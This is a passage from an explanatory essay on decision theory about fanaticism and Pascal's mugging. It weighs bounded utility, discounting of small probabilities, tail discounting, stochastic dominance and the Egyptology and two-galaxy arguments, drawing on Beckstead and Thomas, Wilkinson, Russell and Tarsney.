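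### Putting a limit on utility

An agent that maximises expected utility is fanatical or timid depending only on whether its utility function has an upper limit. If it has none, then for any sure prize x and any probability p, there is a prize y with more than 1/p times the utility of x, so the agent prefers a chance p of y to x for certain.

Suppose instead that an agent gives n years of happy life a utility of n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If each trade costs it 1% of its probability, its expected utility is

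after 4 trades: 0.9606 × 0.9091 = 0.8733

after 5 trades: 0.9510 × 0.9901 = 0.9416

after 6 trades: 0.9415 × 0.9990 = 0.9405

The agent stops after the fifth trade, with a 95% chance of 100,000 years. It would refuse the sixth even if the devil offered 3↑↑↑↑3 years, because the expected utility of the ticket it would receive cannot exceed 0.9415.

A good theoretical reason to accept a limit on utility is that Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility theory, imply one, as Peter Fishburn proved in 1970. We can see roughly why by comparing two independent St Petersburg games, where each prize in the second is worth one unit of utility more than in the first. Without a limit, the first game is better than any prize the second can pay. One of Savage's axioms requires an option to be at least as good as another if you prefer it to every possible result of the other. So the first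 game must be at least as good as the second, although the second is plainly better.

A limit also makes de Blanc's sums converge. But near the limit, the agent becomes almost indifferent to enormous differences. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10^10 extra years of happy life take you very close to the limit, and you choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
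| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The agent chooses A. It gives up an even chance of living 10^70 times as long to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

An agent also needs a lower limit, or a mugger can exploit it with threats, as Yudkowsky's mugger did. But a lower limit has results that are even harder to accept. Suppose the happy years in the table were years of misery, and the extra second on tails belonged to the option with 10^10 years instead of the one with 10^80. An agent near its lower limit would then risk 10^80 years of misery instead of 10^10 to avoid that second. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower limits, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

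### How low must the limit be?

Many muggings still work when the limit on utility is high. Bostrom's Pascal handed over his wallet for a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 happy days, and he would still do so if his utility stopped rising at 10^20 days. The stranger who asked for five dollars had a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise, and the agent valued the five dollars at a thousandth of a life. If the agent values lives equally up to a limit of 8 billion, roughly everyone on Earth, the promise can be worth up to eight lives in expectation, so the agent pays. To be sure of refusing, the agent needs a limit below a million lives, but then it values saving everyone on Earth no more than saving a million people.

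(Paying isn't obviously wrong at these odds. People do insure themselves against remote disasters, and a one-in-a-billion chance isn't 10^-316.)

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), objects that a limit on utility makes choices depend on scale. He compares a sure value of 1 with a 90% chance of 2. On the function above, with n now standing for units of value, these have expected utilities of 0.0010 and 0.0018, so the gamble is better. If we multiply every value by 10,000, the expected utilities become 0.909 and 0.857, so the sure value is better. This reversal would make sense for money, since a rich person has less use for an extra dollar. Wilkinson thinks it makes no sense for moral value, because each additional happy life should add as much value as the one before.

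Bounded agents also pursue long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, historians in a utopia believe that the past was as good as the present, but they can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible history. The citizens must choose between a policy that helps everyone alive if the records are true and one that helps a few people if the records are false. Suppose that, if the records are true, the world is so close to the upper bound on utility that helping everyone would add only 10^-12. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the records are false, and helping a few people would then add 10^-4, the second policy has an expected gain of 10^-10. That is about a hundred times the expected gain of the first policy, even though the second will almost certainly help nobody.

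There is also the question of whether the agent is certain that the limit is right. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to total utilitarianism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it. If the agent treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, its overall utility function becomes

U = a × (bounded utility) + b × (total welfare)

for some positive a and b. However small b is, U has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from a theorem of John Harsanyi's and one further assumption, that the agent prefers an option that is better on one of the theories it takes seriously and no worse on the rest. The leverage penalty had the same weakness, since even slight doubt about it brought the mugger back. The agent could avoid the result by acting only on the moral theory it thinks most likely, a rule that some philosophers defend, but it would then ignore the other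 theories even when they had almost as much support.

Risk aversion can't replace a bound on utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a gamble that gives a prize y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has value r(p) × u(y), where r is a function that can shrink small probabilities. If r(p) is p², for example, a probability of 10^-20 is weighted as 10^-40. The mugger can offset this by promising a prize with 10^20 times the utility.

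### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of the idea.

Monton objects to taking these gambles on the grounds that you only live once. Maximising expected value is usually a good policy in the long run, because gains and losses average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough to expect a 10^-20 chance to succeed. Wilkinson replies that a great many people make moral choices, so these gambles may eventually succeed if everyone takes them. But even if 10 billion people each took a million such gambles, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about one in 10,000. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but he concedes that his reply isn't decisive.

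Smith argues that because nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, a rule that lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of zero should also let us ignore those with a probability below some small margin, ε. Wilkinson replies that the same argument applies to the new rule, so we could ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. But Smith doesn't need the same margin in every decision. In his preferred version, when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, the margin is smaller than the probability of the least likely one. This avoids Wilkinson's objection but does nothing to rule out fanaticism.

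A more basic problem with a fixed threshold is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, and a rescue plan will save between 1,001 and 11,000 people, with each number equally likely. Each exact number has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the agent ignores them all and sees no reason to adopt the plan. If it described the outcome as "at least 1,001 people saved", the probability would be 1. Pietro Cibinel has raised this problem. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a principled way to tell these lotteries from the problematic ones.

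Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair they call *tail discounting*. The agent ignores a result only if the chance of doing at least that well, or the chance of doing at least that badly, is below the threshold. It uses the ignored results only to break ties. For the rescue plan, this removes a few of the highest and lowest numbers and keeps the rest. The remaining utilities lie between two finite values, so an agent with a universal prior also has a finite expected utility, except when it has to break a tie.

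But under tail discounting, probability becomes infinitely more important than value close to the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, saving one person with a probability just above it is better than saving 10^80 people with a probability just below it. It also permits long shots that seem just as bad as the ones it rules out. If the mugger's offer has a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, it can still outweigh any sure good, as long as the mugger names a large enough number.

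How we divide up decisions also matters. Suppose 40 million flights take off each year, each with a one-in-two-million chance of crashing. An airline regulator that ignored every risk below one in a million would spend nothing to make any single flight safer, and about 20 planes would crash every year.

### Paying twice for the same ticket

Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can also lose money and get nothing in return. They violate the *independence axiom*, which says that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second.

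Consider an agent that ignores chances below 1 in 1,000. It holds a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming active. If the ticket becomes active, it has a 1 in 20 chance of saving a million people. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000, so the agent treats the ticket as worthless. For five dollars, a dealer offers to replace it with a ticket that is certain to save one person if it becomes active. The agent agrees, because it values a hundredth of a life at more than five dollars.

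Suppose the ticket becomes active. A 1 in 20 chance of saving a million people is now large enough to count, so the agent pays another five dollars to swap back. It has spent ten dollars to get its original ticket back. If the ticket never becomes active, the agent has spent five dollars for nothing. An agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first, but it would then be willing to pay somebody to stop it from swapping back.

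### A rule that only forbids the worse bet

Christian Tarsney proposed a weaker rule, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. This rule ranks Colyvan's Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game, which expected utility can't do.

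The rule says very little about isolated choices. Even a 99.9% chance of saving 10^80 people doesn't dominate saving one person for certain, since the sure option is more likely to save at least one. It says more once we include everything the agent can't affect, such as the number of happy lives in distant galaxies. Call this background value B, and suppose the agent's choice tells it nothing about B. A chance p of adding V dominates a sure gain of v if V is greater than v and, for every total t,

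p × P(t − V < B ≤ t) ≥ P(t − v < B ≤ t)

with a strict inequality for some t. The right-hand side is the probability that the background fails to exceed t but a gain of v takes the total past it. The left-hand side is the probability that V does the same, reduced by p because the gamble usually fails.

If the background is so uncertain that its probability hardly varies over a stretch of V lives, the two probabilities are nearly proportional to V and v, and the condition becomes roughly pV ≥ v, the ordinary comparison of expected values. But the left-hand side of the exact condition can never exceed p, so if some stretch of length v has a probability greater than p, the gamble can't dominate, however large V is.

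Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the background follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose middle 50% spans two billion lives. No interval one life wide then has a probability above about 3 × 10^-10. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million people dominates saving one person for certain, so the agent must take the gamble. But the agent is permitted to keep its five dollars rather than pay for a 10^-20 chance of saving 10^30 people.

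This result is attractive because the rule requires an agent to take moderate risks but permits it to ignore extreme ones. However, the rule also permits the agent to pay. Whether the agent may refuse depends on how much it knows about distant galaxies, because paying would dominate refusing if the distribution were 10^21 times wider.

### The argument from ancient Egypt

In Wilkinson's main example, you can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people would choose the bednets. Wilkinson finds this intuition strong but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people thought that an operation with a 1% risk of permanent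 harm was no worse than one with no risk.

His strongest arguments concern people and places that the agent can't affect. Suppose the agent's utility is n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of happy people who ever live, and it can either create 100 more happy lives for certain or take a 15% chance of creating 1,000. The expected gain in utility depends on how many people have already lived:

| | Nobody has lived before | 10,000 people lived in ancient Egypt |
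|---|---|---|
| 100 lives for certain | 0.0909 | 0.0008 |
| 15% chance of 1,000 lives | 0.0750 | 0.0011 |

The agent has to study Egyptology before it can choose, although nothing it does will affect the ancient Egyptians. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about other galaxies.

Some utility functions avoid this reversal. With 1 − 2^(−n/1,000), for example, adding 10,000 lives shrinks all the differences in the table by the same factor, so the order stays the same. But if n can be negative in worlds with more suffering than happiness, this function has no lower limit, so a mugger can exploit it with threats.

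Wilkinson has another argument for people who accept that a known background shouldn't matter. An agent that ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 prefers saving one person for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million. But if the agent is uncertain about the value of life in the ancient Indus Valley, and this uncertainty follows the wide Cauchy distribution, the gamble dominates and the agent must take it. (No valley could have held billions of people, but the argument works with any remote part of the world.) Yet the agent knows that if it studied the valley for years and learned the truth, it would prefer the sure option whatever it found. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd for the agent not to prefer the sure option now.

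### Two galaxies and a bonus coin

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the general principles behind these arguments lead to contradictions. One of these principles is *separability*, the principle that if X is better than Y, it is still better when you add the same uncertain background to both.

Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let X and Y be games that create 1, 3, 7 or more lives with the same probabilities. W dominates both. Russell links the games with a bonus coin:

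| Bonus coin | X creates | Y creates | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W |

Suppose X takes place here and Y in a distant galaxy. W is better than X here and better than Y there, so by separability two copies of W, one in each place, must be better than X and Y together. But the two pairs always create exactly the same number of lives, so neither can be better than the other.

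The argument from the Indus Valley has a similar flaw. It relies on the principle that if X isn't better than Y whatever you would learn, X isn't better than Y now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. A fanatic has to accept that some gambles are better than any of their own prizes. Suppose a slightly improved version of one such gamble is played separately. Whatever prize you learn it has paid, that prize is no better than the unplayed original. The principle then implies that the improved gamble isn't better than the original, but stochastic dominance implies that it is.

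Restricted versions of the principles do support fanaticism. If separability applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, it no longer conflicts with dominance, and Russell shows that the two then imply fanaticism if gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. He doubts that the restriction has a good justification. The restricted principle also wouldn't apply to an agent with a universal prior, which always contains infinitely many hypotheses. Russell doesn't say whether fanaticism is true, and thinks that every consistent view is very strange. Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) that the premises of the Egyptology argument can survive these objections. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that intuitions against fanaticism can't be maintained in full generality.

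Accepting fanaticism also brings back Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. If its members are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to create it instead of building a utopia, and they will continue even as they become more certain of failure.

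In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's tickets differently. He thinks we can stop using decision theory when values become huge, since people managed without it for most of history. That is sensible advice for a person, but an agent following it still wouldn't know which of the devil's trades to refuse. If the agent needs a rule for when to stop calculating, that rule will make it timid at some point in the chain.

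### When the probability is large or the stakes are small

These remedies target tiny chances of enormous payoffs, so they do little for an agent whose prior makes the strange hypothesis likely. The agent with the dogmatic prior already has bounded rewards, and it gives hell a probability of 95%, far above any threshold for ignoring small probabilities. Tarsney's rule would let it try the other lever, because neither lever dominates, but would also let it stay where it is forever. A threshold also fails when the agent thinks the simulators are probably real.

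Ignoring small probabilities makes some of the anthropic cases worse. On the self-sampling assumption, Adam puts the chance that the deer won't come at about 1 in 100,000. If he ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, he stays in bed however terrible expulsion from Eden would be. With the same threshold, the presumptuous philosopher would ignore his two-in-a-million chance of losing the second bet and stake any amount, not just $500 million.

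Bounding utility makes little difference to either of them. An agent that combines the self-indication assumption with a universal prior can't use any of the remedies, because its weights sum to infinity and can't be normalized into probabilities. It therefore has no probabilities to ignore, compare for dominance or multiply by a bounded utility.
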